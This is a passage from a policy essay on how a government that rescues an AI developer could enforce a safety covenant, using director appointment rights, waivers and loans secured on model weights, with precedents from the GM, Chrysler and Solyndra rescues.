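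A government that holds shares can't penalize a breach by raising the interest rate, as a lender can. In the 2008 bank rescue, the Treasury's shares came with a right to appoint two directors if a bank missed six quarterly dividends. A rescue agreement with an AI developer could let the government appoint directors, or require the company to replace the responsible executive, after a serious breach of the safety framework. Either would penalize the managers who made the decision more than the firm, which is an advantage over most financial penalties. Lenders could include the same rights in a loan.

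### Why a government rarely calls a default

A government rescues a company because it thinks the company's collapse would do too much damage. If it called a default a few months later, it would cause that same collapse, often faster, because other lenders' contracts usually let them demand repayment when one loan defaults.

The prospect of losing money also discourages the government from demanding repayment after a breach. Suppose a developer owes the government $10 billion. If the government demands repayment, the company fails and the government recovers 20%, or $2 billion. If the government waives the breach, the company has a 60% chance of surviving and repaying everything, and a 40% chance of failing anyway with the same 20% recovery. The expected repayment is then 0.6 × $10 billion + 0.4 × $2 billion, or $6.8 billion, which is $4.8 billion more than the government would recover by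 demanding repayment.

In the earlier example, the safeguards would prevent an average of $8 billion of harm if the model had crossed the threshold. Even if calling a default prevented all of that harm, it would be worthwhile only if there were more than a 60% chance that the model had crossed it. Halting payments would usually achieve as much at far lower cost.

Past rescues fit this reasoning. In March 2009 the US government concluded that neither General Motors nor Chrysler had shown it could become viable, which entitled the government to call in their loans. Instead, it gave Chrysler 30 more days and General Motors 60, funded their operations in the meantime, and forced out General Motors' chief executive. Both companies then went through bankruptcy with government financing, on terms the government largely set.

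Solyndra, a solar panel maker with a $535 million federal loan guarantee, broke a term of its financing in late 2010. Early the next year, the Energy Department restructured the deal and agreed that investors who put in new money would be repaid before taxpayers. Solyndra went bankrupt that September, and the government lost most of what it had lent. Officials may have had good reasons to keep the company alive, but waiving the breach made the government's loss harder to limit.

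A company that expects the state to cover its losses takes less care to avoid them, a problem the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. Similarly, a company that expects a waiver would take less care over its safety covenant. The AI Now Institute proposes automatic repayment after a breach, but everyone would know that the government could amend the contract at the last minute, and it would have the same strong reasons to do so as it would to grant a waiver. Smaller automatic penalties are more believable because a government can let a payment lapse or a director take a seat without bringing the company down.

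Waivers should also be slow and public. The rules could require both the Treasury and the body that judges safety to agree to each one, and the government to publish its reasons within a week. Officials might still waive a serious breach, but they would have to defend the decision before they knew whether any harm had resulted.

Default also has a drawback that would not arise with a bank or car company. If a developer collapsed, its most valuable property might be its model weights, and creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might have no safety framework. The government could reduce this danger by taking the weights as security for its loan, which would give it a strong position in any sale. It should also state in advance that it would keep paying to protect the weights until a buyer accepted the covenant.
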